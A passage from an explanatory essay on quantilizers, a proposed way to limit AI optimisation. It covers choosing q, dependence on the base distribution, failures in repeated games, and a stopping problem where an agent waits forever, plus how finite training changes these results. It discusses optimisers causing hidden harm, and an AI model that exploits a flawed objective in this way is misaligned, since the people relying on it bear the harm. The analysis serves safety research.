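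The limit on probabilities also produces a best option where there was none. If the agent may make each number at most eight times as likely as it is in the base distribution, it can't do better than to give every number from 4 upwards the highest probability allowed. MIRI reports that, in general, quantilizers are optimal among strategies that satisfy this restriction on cost.

But if only the numbers matter, no q is best either, because a smaller q is always better. With q = 1/16, the quantilizer names 5 or more, and with q = 1/32, it names 6 or more. We need to know how much hidden harm is acceptable before we can choose q.

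The base distribution largely determines what the quantilizer does. If we added a million to every number in the example, the top eighth would start at 1,000,004. The quantilizer also offers little protection if harmful actions are common in the base distribution. According to *When to use quantilization*, the underlying assumption is that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should not overlook mistakes that the teacher often makes. MIRI says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

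MIRI also says quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with q = 1/8 selects separately in each of ten rounds, it may make some sequences of actions more than a billion (8¹⁰) times as likely as before.

In the stopping problem, a quantilizer can even wait forever. Suppose the base policy stops with probability 1/2 at each step. A quantilizer that selects a whole stopping time from the top eighth stops at step 4 or later and has an expected reward of about 0.958. But a quantilizer that selects each action separately may rate "wait" by the upper limit of the rewards it can lead to, which is always 1. "Wait" then makes up the top half of the base distribution at every step, so an agent with q = 1/8 always waits and gets 0.

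### Trained systems

The results so far are theorems about which policies exist or how an ideal agent would behave, not findings from experiments on trained systems. Training may fail to find a good policy even when one exists. A trained system's finite resources also change the problem.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers methods that train an agent by rewarding it. All the algorithms it sets out choose from finite sets of actions, so some action always has the highest estimated value. If training ends every attempt after 1,000 steps and gives no reward to an agent that is still waiting, stopping at step 1,000 is optimal in the undiscounted stopping problem. Rounding can have a similar effect, because a computer that stores prizes in the common 64-bit format rounds 1 − 2⁻ⁿ to exactly 1 from step 54 onwards, so no later step offers a larger prize than step 54.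 A neural network with a fixed number of parameters of limited precision also has only finitely many settings, so at least one of them must be as good as any other.

We can't infer from this which policy training would produce. The prizes at steps 20 and 21 differ by less than one part in two million, so they would be hard to distinguish using a method that estimates them from noisy samples. An agent trained this way might stop around step 20, or much earlier, without applying any standard of what is good enough.

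An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values could also make the mistake of always waiting if its estimates for later steps were too high. If training then gave it a reward of 0 at the end of each attempt, those estimates would tend to fall. The ideal agent in the stopping problem gets no such correction, because it correctly estimates that it could still get almost 1 by stopping later.
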